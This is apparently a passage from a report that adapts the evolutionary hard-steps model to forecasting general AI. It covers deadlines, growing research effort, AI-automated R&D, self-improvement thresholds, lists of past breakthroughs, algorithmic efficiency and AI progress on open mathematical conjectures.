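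Engineers could avoid much of this work. Evolution did not specifically select for intelligence, and often selected against it, because large brains use a lot of energy and slow down growth. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that cutting out such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but that they have no good way to tell which. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would make the project practical at the lower end of their range, while 5 would not be nearly enough.

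Without that estimate, the argument rests on the more general premise that anything evolution does reliably is not extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this premise needs support from something other than evolution, such as the record of AI research. Anyone confident enough in AI researchers would not need the evolutionary argument, since they would expect researchers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

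### Why the bound gives no dates

A step counts as hard for evolution only if it takes billions of years or more on average, so a step that takes ten million years is easy. The six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees may contain at most one hard step, but they could contain dozens of easy ones, and researchers might need a separate insight to reproduce each of them. A step that was hard for evolution may also require no new insight, if computers already do the same job. Five hard steps in the history of life are therefore not evidence that AI research is missing five insights.

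Evolutionary time also doesn't convert to research time at a fixed rate. Shulman notes that the advantage of intelligent search may vary from problem to problem, so a million years of evolution might correspond to an afternoon's work in one case and a century's in another. The conclusion of the original argument was that human-level AI would arrive "before long". Shulman and Bostrom grant for the sake of argument that a problem that isn't extremely difficult will be solved before too long, but they never give a number of years.

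Shulman tentatively concludes that if a human brain is not much harder to produce than a chimpanzee's, human-level AI might arrive soon after AI reaches the level of a chimpanzee or even a mouse. This assumes that AI systems acquire abilities in roughly the same order as animals did, but in 2012 software was already superhuman in many fields and still could not match a mouse in others.

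## Where AI research departs from the model

Forecasters can't date general AI from evolution's hard steps, so using the model means applying it directly to AI research. The formulas for waiting times carry over easily because they require only rates. The even spacing of hard steps also depends on every step having been completed, on there being a deadline, and on the search running at about the same intensity throughout. AI research differs from evolution on all three points and on several smaller ones.

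| | Evolution on Earth | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The chain finished, or nobody could study it | The chain is unfinished, and people study it anyway |
| Deadline | The Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable | None that anyone knows of |
| Effort | Roughly constant, in Carter's version | Growing fast |
| Failed attempts | Leave no lesson behind | Often narrow the search |
| Poor routes | Can shut out better ones | Researchers can go back and start again |
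| Completed steps | Can die out | Survive in print, unless a company keeps them secret |
| Outside conditions | Perhaps oxygen | Perhaps faster hardware |

### Past gaps count as evidence

The dates of evolution's hard steps are almost no evidence of how difficult the steps were, because no observers evolved where the steps took too long. People can study the history of AI research whether or not it succeeds. A hard insight will usually come after a long gap, so they can use the length of the gap as evidence of how hard the insight was.

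Suppose a field found three insights in its first 45 years. One theory gives each insight an expected time of 15 years, and another gives each 150 years. The record is 67 times as likely under the first theory. Now suppose that, as with evolution, nobody could have seen the record unless all three insights had arrived within 70 years. The two theories then explain the record about equally well. The chance of three insights in 70 years is 84% under the 15-year theory and 1.2% under the 150-year theory, but this difference is no longer evidence for the first theory, because nobody could have seen a failure.

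The calculation should also include the time spent so far on the search still under way. If the field has gone another 25 years without a fourth insight, the odds in favor of the 15-year theory drop from 67:1 to 15:1.

The length of a single gap between insights is weak evidence of how hard an insight was. After a ten-year gap, the 80% confidence interval for the insight's expected time runs from about 4 to 95 years. If three insights are equally hard and their gaps add up to 45 years, the interval for each insight's expected time is 8.5 to 41 years.

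A selection effect could return in one case, if general AI would kill everyone. People could then only ever observe a history in which it had not been built, so by Carter's reasoning, its absence so far would be weaker evidence that it is hard to build.

### A deadline the forecaster chooses

The hard-steps model uses the Sun's lifetime as its deadline, but an AI forecaster can pick any date and ask what would have to happen for general AI to arrive by then. The resulting forecast is conditional and describes only the cases where every step is completed by that date.

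Suppose researchers must find three missing insights in order, each with an expected time of thirty years. Finding all three takes ninety years on average, and the chance of doing so within ten is about 0.5%. When that happens, each insight takes about two and a half years on average.

| Chosen deadline | Chance of all three insights | Average gap if they arrive in time | Average time left over |
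|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.5% | 2.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 20 years | 3% | 4.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 50 years | 23% | 11 years | 16 years |
| 100 years | 65% | 20 years | 41 years |

The average gap depends mostly on the chosen date, at least when the date is early enough to make the insights hard. The first row's average gap of two and a half years applies to only about one world in two hundred, so it does not predict how often insights will come. In that example, the expected time to the next insight is thirty years.

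The conditional forecast is more useful as a schedule to check events against. If five years pass without an insight, the chance of finishing by year ten falls to 0.07%, about a seventh of its original value. If the first insight arrives after two and a half years, the chance rises about five and a half times, to 2.6%. If it arrives just before year seven, the chance is unchanged, because having one fewer insight to find offsets the lost time.

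These figures assume that the forecaster knows the rates. Suppose instead that the insights all have the same expected time, which the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be ten years or fifty. The average is still thirty years, but the chance of finishing within ten years rises from 0.5% to 4%. Nearly 99% of that chance comes from the ten-year case. A quick success would therefore be strong evidence that the insights weren't very hard, although the gaps between them would be little evidence of their relative difficulty.

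### Funding slumps, pauses and rivals

A collapse in funding is the closest thing AI research has to a natural deadline, but nobody knows when one would come. If funding has a constant chance of collapsing and lasts ten years on average, the three insights all arrive before the collapse in 1.6% of cases. In those cases, the gaps between insights average seven and a half years, three times as long as with a fixed ten-year deadline, because most of those cases come from unusually long periods of funding.

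Slumps also differ from the death of a planet because researchers can cause them by failing to make progress. If investors gave up whenever five years passed without an insight, the chain would finish in only 0.36% of cases, with gaps averaging 2.4 years. If the insights were ten times harder, success would be far rarer, but the gaps would still average about two and a half years. Someone who looks only at fields that kept their funding will therefore find short gaps however hard the insights are, so the selection effect returns. It is weaker for AI as a whole because the field has recovered from several slumps and its long gaps are still in the record.

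A two-year pause in research would reduce the chance of finishing by year ten from 0.48% to 0.26%, but would add only two years to the ninety-year average time to finish. A pause is no longer a remote possibility. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a proposal by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for a verifiable way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development worldwide. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that in September 2026 several company leaders called for a slower pace and President Trump rejected the idea of new rules. A pause that applied only to training large models might allow much of the search for insights to continue.

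For a single company that wants to be first, the deadline might be a rival's success. Hanson and colleagues use a similar deadline to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. If some civilizations expand quickly and fill all the available space, others can only arise before that happens. But a rival's success doesn't limit when general AI can arrive, because general AI will already have arrived when the rival succeeds.

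### When effort grows

If the chance of an insight rises in proportion to research effort, hard steps are evenly spaced in cumulative effort rather than in calendar time.

Suppose effort grows as e^(0.2t), or about 22% a year, and four hard insights all arrive within twenty years. The cumulative effort by year t is (e^(0.2t) − 1)/0.2. On average, the insights arrive after one fifth, two fifths, three fifths and four fifths of the twenty-year total, which researchers reach after 12.3, 15.6, 17.5 and 18.9 years. (The average arrival times are slightly earlier, at 10.7, 14.8, 17.2 and 18.8 years.) A historian who ignored the growth in effort might conclude that the first insight was the hardest, or that each one made the next easier to find.

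If insights arrived every five years while effort grew at this rate, each would have taken 2.7 times as much effort as the one before. Steady discovery in a growing field is therefore evidence that discoveries are getting harder.

Effort in AI has grown much faster than 22% a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If effort triples every year and the chance of an insight grows in proportion, the average positions of four hard insights all fall within the last eighteen months of the window, however long the window is. If the chance grows only as the square root of effort, which might happen because teams duplicate each other's work, the positions spread over about three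 years.

Growing effort has an even larger effect on a forward-looking forecast. In the earlier example, each of the three insights has an expected time of thirty years at today's level of effort, and the chance of finding all three within ten years is 0.5%. If effort grows by 22% a year, researchers do almost 32 years' worth of work at today's rate in those ten years, and the chance rises to 9%. The chance within twenty years rises from 3% to over 99% if the growth continues throughout, or to 68% if it stops after ten years. Cunningham and colleagues warn that power supplies, capital or the size of the economy could limit further growth in computing power. They also report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

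But the insights may also be getting harder. If the three would take 30, 90 and 270 years at today's effort, the chance of finding them all within ten years falls back to 0.5% despite the growth in effort. Something like this seems to have happened with ordinary improvements. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that research effort has roughly tripled each year, and so has algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Efficiency therefore improved at a steady percentage rate while effort grew rapidly. If the difficulty had stayed constant, that rate would have been expected to rise. It is unclear whether major insights follow the same pattern, because an average over many small improvements could hide them.

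### AI systems as researchers

Since 2026, AI has contributed part of the growing research effort. Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index that rates its research and development tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, full autonomy would require an AI system to identify the problem, solve it and deploy the solution. Identifying the problem could matter most when progress depends on a chain of insights.

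The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research moves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, looked at speed during an eleven-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

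The estimate is fragile. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative.

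Some of the earlier acceleration may have come from a new method rather than extra labour. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but that the data were best described by a faster trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a slower one for other models. If so, one insight sped up the progress that followed it.

If the measured acceleration applied in full to the search for insights, it would greatly raise the chance of finding all three within ten years. Doubling the rates in the example raises that chance from 0.5% to 3%, and Lorica's range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives a chance between 0.6% and 7%.

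The hard-steps model may not fully apply to AI research. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples, and note that many people think current agents only reach the low-hanging fruit. Suppose general AI needs the three hard insights plus thirty easier problems that take 0.2 years each, for an average total of 96 years. An AI system that solves only the easier problems ten times faster would save 5.4 years, or less than 6% of the total.

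Cunningham and colleagues show how a similar bottleneck can end a burst of progress. If two parts of training use equal amounts of computing power and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with choosing a new architecture. They also think it plausible that AI agents will make steady measurable improvements while remaining less effective at "developing major breakthroughs", such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. They acknowledge that a narrow system might find such a breakthrough by accident while pursuing better benchmark scores.

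The direct evidence about AI's ideas is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which a Claude model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. They also cite a study in which judges rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. Choosing well among possible next experiments is useful, but a person or an AI could become very good at it without ever having an idea that opens a new line of research.

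People can be a bottleneck too. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that in March 2026 AI agents at Anthropic began working more total hours than its human staff, but that they spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Computing power may be another bottleneck. According to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and additional researchers, human or AI, would compete for it. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, though Infobae notes that METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

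### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Better AI might speed up research, which would produce still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this loop must be before progress would keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

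return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1.

Effort and efficiency both tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. The last quantity is about 6.5, so 15% more efficiency adds roughly one point to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point makes research about 15% more productive, because that would eventually raise efficiency by 15% and add another point.

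Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI tools brought little clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

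The comparison depends heavily on the inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But a METR survey of technical workers found productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for determining whether the threshold has been crossed.

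Later steps could come faster even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because growing staff and computing power can also speed up research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise distinguishes rapid progress from self-amplification, since progress can be rapid without self-amplification, which can itself begin before anyone notices an acceleration.

A speed-up that comes with each insight also affects the gaps between insights differently from one that comes with time. Suppose each insight doubles the rate at which researchers find the next, so the expected times are 30, 15 and 7.5 years instead of 30 years each. The average total falls from 90 to 52.5 years, and the chance of finishing within ten years rises from 0.5% to 2.8%. But when researchers do finish within ten years, the gaps average 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2 years, which is almost even. The rate is constant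 during each search, so the insights differ only in difficulty, and most of that difference disappears from the gaps in cases that meet the deadline. The gaps shrink noticeably only if research also speeds up during a search, or if the later insights become too easy to count as hard.

The 2026 evidence supports the view that AI is speeding up research tasks with clear answers. There is much less evidence that hard insights will come faster, because nobody has yet measured how much AI shortens the wait for one.

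### Learning from failed attempts

The model assumes that failed attempts teach nothing, which is rarely true in AI because researchers record what they try. The important question is how the lessons change the chance of success over time.

Researchers might rule out ideas as they search. Suppose each insight is equally likely to be anywhere on a list of ideas that takes sixty years to work through, so finding it still takes thirty years on average. The chance of finding all three insights within ten years is then 0.08%, compared with 0.5% for a memoryless search, in which failed attempts provide no information. The memoryless search has the better chance because its thirty-year average combines many quick successes with a few extremely long waits. Working through a list avoids those long waits, so for the average to stay the same, there must also be fewer quick successes. In the rare cases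 where all three insights are found within ten years, each still takes two and a half years on average.

If failures build up knowledge, the chance of success might instead rise in proportion to the time spent on an insight. With the same thirty-year average, the chance of completing all three insights within ten years is about 1 in 140,000. The gaps between insights remain even, so forecasters can mostly ignore this kind of learning when they rely on that spacing, but they need to account for it when estimating the probability.

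Researchers may also try the most promising ideas first, so the rate of success falls as a search goes on. If the chance of finding an insight within time t grows as the square root of t, each of three hard insights takes a fifth of the window on average, and two fifths remain at the end. The gaps between insights are still equal on average, but an estimate of the number of insights based on the leftover time would be too low.

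Lessons that carry over from one insight to the next break the even spacing. If a field's general knowledge raises its rate of discovery in proportion to the field's age, the effect resembles that of growing effort. Four hard insights in twenty years would then fall, on average, near years 8.9, 12.6, 15.5 and 17.9.

### Several routes and separate teams

General AI may be reachable in more than one way, and a route with fewer hard insights can change the forecast completely.

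Suppose there is an alternative to the three insights, a single idea with an expected time of 600 years, while the chain of three takes ninety years on average. The single idea has a 1.7% chance of success within ten years, more than three times that of the chain, because it needs only one breakthrough instead of three. The chain overtakes it after about 21 years, and by year 100 the chances are 65% for the chain and 15% for the single idea. If different groups pursue both, about three quarters of the successes in the first ten years come from the single idea. A forecaster who has studied only the main route can therefore badly underestimate the chance of success in the next decade, even if their forecast for the century is roughly right.

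The model also assumes that once someone completes a step, everyone can start on the next, but companies evidently keep some useful findings secret. Anthropic, for example, told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Companies that share nothing must each complete the whole chain alone, like separate planets. If the effort in the three-insight example is divided equally among five such companies, the chance that at least one finishes within ten years falls from 0.48% to 0.023%, about a twentieth. Hanson and colleagues note that their model can allow for many degrees of isolation and mixing between the places where evolution occurs. AI companies are only partly isolated, since researchers change jobs and released products give clues to how they work. Secrecy doesn't change the even spacing of insights within the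 company that succeeds, but a historian who combined dates from all five companies would count some insights more than once.

### Insights that wait for hardware

Some ideas may be useless until computers are fast enough to test them, much as Mills and colleagues argue that evolution had to wait for oxygen.

If work on the second of the three insights can't begin until year six, when the necessary chips become available, the chance of finishing by year ten falls from 0.48% to 0.18%. In the cases where all three insights come by year ten, they arrive on average at 3.6, 7.4 and 8.7 years. The gap before the second is about three times as long as the gap before the third, though both are equally hard, so a wait for chips can make an insight look harder than it was.

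Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that AI algorithms do depend on scale. One study they cite estimates that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training was worth a 1.5-fold saving in computing power each year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, further ideas have no effect until the hardware catches up, even if AI systems produce them in large numbers.

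However, the same evidence would appear if researchers had looked for ideas that suited the hardware they expected to have. They have little reason to develop an algorithm that no existing computer can run. An insight that arrived soon after the right chips might therefore have been possible much earlier if anyone had looked for it.

If an insight is still hard to find once the hardware exists, a forecast should count the wait for it as another delay in the chain. If the insight becomes easy to find with that hardware, its date depends on the price of computing power.

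## What records of past discoveries show

To apply the model to AI, a forecaster needs to know how many insights are missing and how quickly researchers find them. Forecasters can't count the missing insights directly, but past insights should give at least some idea of the rate. Past insights might also show whether discoveries arrive independently and at a steady rate, as the basic model assumes.

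### The Median Group's list

In 2018 the Median Group, a research group, compiled a list of major technical insights in the history of AI and the people who discovered them. It defined an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that lets a system do more without using more resources. This definition was meant to separate the effect of ideas from that of growing computing power. It is broader than the one used so far in this report, because an idea can save resources without being necessary for general AI.

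According to *More Insight Timelines*, a post that proposes similar lists for other fields, the list covers all the insights required for current AI and goes back to China's Han dynasty, which ended in 220 AD. So the earliest entries must be ideas that nobody connected with AI at the time.

The group built an interactive forecasting model on this list. The user guesses what percentage of all AI discoveries people have already made, and the model calculates from that guess how long the rest will take.

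A simplified version shows how much depends on that guess. If researchers have found a share p of the insights in T years and continue at the same average rate, the rest will take T(1 − p)/p years. If we count from 1956, T is 70 years.

| Share already found | Years still needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 630 |
| 25% | 210 |
| 50% | 70 |
| 75% | 23 |
| 90% | 8 |

The starting date matters too. Someone who counted from the end of the Han dynasty and guessed 50% would get about 1,800 years.

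A forecaster who doesn't know what share of the needed insights has already been found might treat every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance of finding the remaining insights within ten years is then 12.5%. Laplace's rule, which doesn't require a list of insights, gives 12.3% when applied to 70 years without general AI.

### Seven breakthroughs in ten years

A shorter list comes from a debate about how soon AGI might arrive. Newman (2025), in *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, compares a slow scenario with a fast one, and includes several major technical breakthroughs among the requirements for the fast one. In his slow scenario, breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come only once every few years. One reader thought they came at least every five years. Another replied that if reasoning models count as a breakthrough, there had been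 seven in about ten years:

| Date | Breakthrough |
|---|---|
| About 2015 | Skip connections, which let signals bypass layers of a network |
| 2017 | Transformers, which replaced networks that read text one word at a time |
| About 2017 | Training with human feedback, and modern methods of learning from rewards |
| 2016–2020 | The hypothesis that larger models trained on more data keep improving |
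| 2022 | Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps |
| 2023–2024 | Very large networks that use only some of their parts for each input |
| 2024 | Training models to reason by rewarding correct answers |

Newman declined to defend his loose notion of a breakthrough or his guess at how often breakthroughs occur, and he hoped someone would attempt a more rigorous analysis.

Seven events in ten years is an average of one every 17 months. If the true rate was constant, its 95% confidence interval runs from one every eight months to one every three and a half years. If general AI needed exactly four more breakthroughs of this kind, the average wait for all four would be about three to fourteen years across that interval.

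Counting only transformers and reasoning models gives two breakthroughs in the same ten years. At that rate, four more would take twenty years on average, and the interval for the time between breakthroughs would run from 17 months to 41 years.

The dates are also a weak test of whether the rate was steady. Two breakthroughs share the year 2017, but if seven events fall at random over ten years, at least two share a year 94% of the time. If the scaling hypothesis dates from 2018, the four-year gap before chain of thought isn't unusual either, because the longest gap in such a record averages 3.4 years.

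With that date, four breakthroughs fall in the first five years and three in the last five. If the rate had doubled halfway through, there would be a 17% chance of three or fewer of the seven falling in the last five years. If it had grown by 50% every year, the chance would be only 0.5%. The list is therefore some evidence that breakthroughs didn't speed up in proportion to the rapid growth of AI research. Breakthroughs may have become harder to find, or people may not yet have recognised the most recent ones.

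### What counts as one insight

Transformers contain skip connections, so the list includes skip connections twice, once on their own and once as part of the transformer. Someone else might split the transformer into several ideas, or treat chain of thought and training for reasoning as one idea. None of these choices is obviously wrong, but they change the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster expects four missing insights to take five years each, and a colleague divides each insight into ten half-year steps.

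| | Four insights, 5 years each | Forty steps, half a year each |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 20 years | 20 years |
| Standard deviation | 10 years | 3.2 years |
| Middle 80% of outcomes | 9 to 33 years | 16 to 24 years |
| Chance of finishing within 10 years | 14% | 0.005% |

The colleague knows no more about AI than the forecaster does, but the Erlang model makes the colleague far more confident. The model assumes that the time each step takes is independent of the others, and random variation averages out much more over forty steps than over four. The extra confidence is justified only if the small steps really do succeed or stall independently, and ten parts of one difficult idea may well stall for the same reason.

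Allowing for a shared error makes the difference much smaller. In an earlier example, the four insights were equally likely to take two years each or eight years each on average, and the standard deviation was 16.7 years. If the work is divided into forty steps, and it is equally likely that they all average 0.2 years or all average 0.8 years, the standard deviation is still 12.6 years. It stays high because dividing the work more finely removes most of the effect of luck but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how difficult the whole job is.

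The average also gives a wrong estimate if a forecaster counts past and missing insights by different standards of importance. Suppose general AI needs four more ideas as important as the transformer. At a rate of seven insights per decade, finding them would take less than six years. If only two of the seven were that important, the estimate should be twenty years.

One remedy is to weight the ideas by importance, as *More Insight Timelines* suggests for a list of insights about AI alignment. A weighted list of AI breakthroughs would at least make explicit how much each one counts, although people could still disagree about the weights.

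### Hindsight

The problem with lists of breakthroughs is that whoever compiles them already knows which lines of research succeeded. The lists also leave out ideas that failed, but this doesn't by itself distort the measured rate, because the gaps between successes include the time researchers spent on those ideas.

In 1985, for example, a similar list would probably have featured expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. Most people listing the origins of today's language models would leave expert systems out. If general AI needs a different approach, future historians may also drop some of the seven breakthroughs and add ideas that few people notice now.

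Slow recognition also makes recent years look less productive than they were. Suppose insights arrive steadily and take an average of three years to be recognised, with exponentially distributed delays. A list compiled after ten years would contain 71% of all the insights but only 27% of those from the last two years, so a historian could easily mistake the steady rate for a slowdown.

### A few large ideas or many small ones

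Measuring how much each idea improved AI systems avoids some of these problems. The usual measure is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much computing power a new method saves.

Older studies suggested that many small improvements add up. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes Katja Grace's 2013 review of progress in chess, go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to this progress as better hardware. The improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. She thought her estimates were optimistic, partly because problems with fast progress attract more attention.

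In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a much less even pattern in language models. An earlier estimate put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. To trace this gain, they trained small models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed.

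Most components gave less than a twofold saving on their own. Multiplying the separate savings gives a predicted 21.7-fold saving over the older type of network, but the improvements overlapped, so the combined saving was only 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy standard of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated along the trend in computing power used to train notable models and estimated an advantage of 77-fold at the 2017 level and 352-fold at the 2023 level.

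A second change also mattered more at larger scales. In 2022 researchers found that developers should increase training data in step with model size, instead of using most of any extra computing power to make the model bigger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this saved another 3.7-fold by 2023. Everything else in their reconstruction contributed 2.6-fold, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold.

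Because the gains multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. The switch to transformers provides 72% of the reconstructed gain, and the two changes together provide 88%. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the reconstructed gain. Even if many small ideas explained all of that difference, the two changes would still account for about 72% of the 22,000-fold gain.

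This evidence suggests that a few ideas account for most of the gains, which is closer to a few hard steps than to steady progress through many small ones. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes in architecture, and suggest that future progress may also depend on new architectures.

However, the extrapolation is very long. Their largest models had under 30 million parameters, so small errors in the measured trends could greatly change the figures for 2023. They also didn't run their own tests of training data or of methods introduced after 2023, including most work on reasoning.

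Their results also show that steady gains in efficiency don't imply a steady rate of discovery. The transformer was a single invention, made in 2017, but its measured benefit kept rising as developers spent more on computing. A series of ever larger modern transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over a standard transformer.

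A large gain in efficiency doesn't prove that an insight was necessary, either. According to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the computing power used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 352-fold increase takes a little over four years. The transformer may therefore have saved several years and a great deal of money without being necessary for general AI. This assumes that LSTMs would have kept improving as extrapolated, and that someone would have paid for the extra computing.

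Better training data complicates the count further. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in models with improvements in their training text between 2019 and 2025. The early text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections drew on the whole internet and used trained filters to predict which pages would help a model learn. They found that most of the progress came from data, though they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that better data may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. A trained filter is itself an idea, so people may disagree about whether to count it as an insight or as better data.

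Readers also disagreed about how much single ideas matter in the discussion of *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a cross-posted version of Newman's essay. One argued that progress depends mostly on picking the right trick and applying it to a big enough model. Another thought that engineering was most of the work and that fast execution mattered at least as much as good judgment about ideas. The first reader added that a new trick must work with many existing ones, and that fitting it in can take considerable skill. An insight may therefore be useless for some time after its discovery. This would add a delay to the chain, which wouldn't appear in a list of publication dates.

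### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics has much longer records, and its problems have clearer start and end dates. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the waiting times closely fit an exponential distribution with a half-life of 117 years.

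The analysis includes conjectures that were still open. Leaving them out would make the waits look too short, because the hardest problems are the most likely to remain unsolved. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics, treats the time each open conjecture has lasted so far as a minimum for its total wait.

A half-life of 117 years means a constant chance of about 0.6% a year and an average wait of 169 years. At first sight this is good support for the memoryless model, under which a conjecture open for a century is no more likely to be proved in the next year than a new one.

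The fit is almost too good, though. Conjectures surely differ in difficulty, and the easy ones would tend to be solved first, so the overall rate of solution should fall over time. Suppose half of them had a half-life of 40 years and the other half 400 years. About half would still be open after 117 years, as in the data, but 27% would be open after 351 years, compared with 12.5% if they all had the same constant rate.

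Growth in the number of mathematicians may have cancelled this effect. There are far more today than two centuries ago, which should have raised the chance of solving any given problem. The two opposite trends could produce a constant overall rate even if no single problem had a constant rate.

Bergal also warns that the sample is biased. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, and a problem may become famous because it is hard. The far end of the curve also has few data points.

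She suggests that the result could help set a starting estimate for theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones. However, a conjecture is a precise question, and people can tell when someone has answered it. A missing AI insight usually has no agreed statement, so nobody can say when the search for it began.

### When AI systems started solving open problems

The historical rate stopped being a reliable guide in 2026. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quoted the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI models were good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit". He warned that their successes were scattered among many unreported failures.

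Stronger results soon followed. On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem posed by Paul Erdős. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. On 1 August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems whose main results had not been improved for at least ten years. Quanta Magazine quotes Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, as saying that the models are dramatically changing mathematical research.

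We can't calculate a success rate from announcements alone, because nobody outside the companies knows how many problems the models attempted. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids this by testing AI systems on a fixed set of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for those that seemed most difficult and interesting. Each system had $300 and 72 hours per problem to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check.

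Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports first results in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of over $220,000.

The repeated attempts allow a rough test of whether success is a matter of luck:

| Problem number | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
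| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| All the others | 0 of 172 |

If every problem had the same chance of being solved per attempt, that chance would be about 7%, and six successes in a row on one problem would be extremely unlikely. So the problems clearly differ in difficulty. Two of them looked like easy steps for Astra, and luck seems to have mattered for the next three. We can conclude little about any single problem in the last row, because three failures are compatible with a chance of success as high as 63% per attempt.

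By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, including any found without AI. The rate Bergal found for famous conjectures would yield about 0.1 solutions in three months. The two sets of problems are not strictly comparable, but a 170-fold difference is far too large for that to explain.

The 17 solutions still don't establish a new steady rate. OpenAI released over 700 proofs in October that solved many of the problems, and their shared date is the publication date. The chance of solving a problem may jump when a more capable AI model appears and change little in between. A statistical model with a constant rate would be wrong both before and after such a jump.

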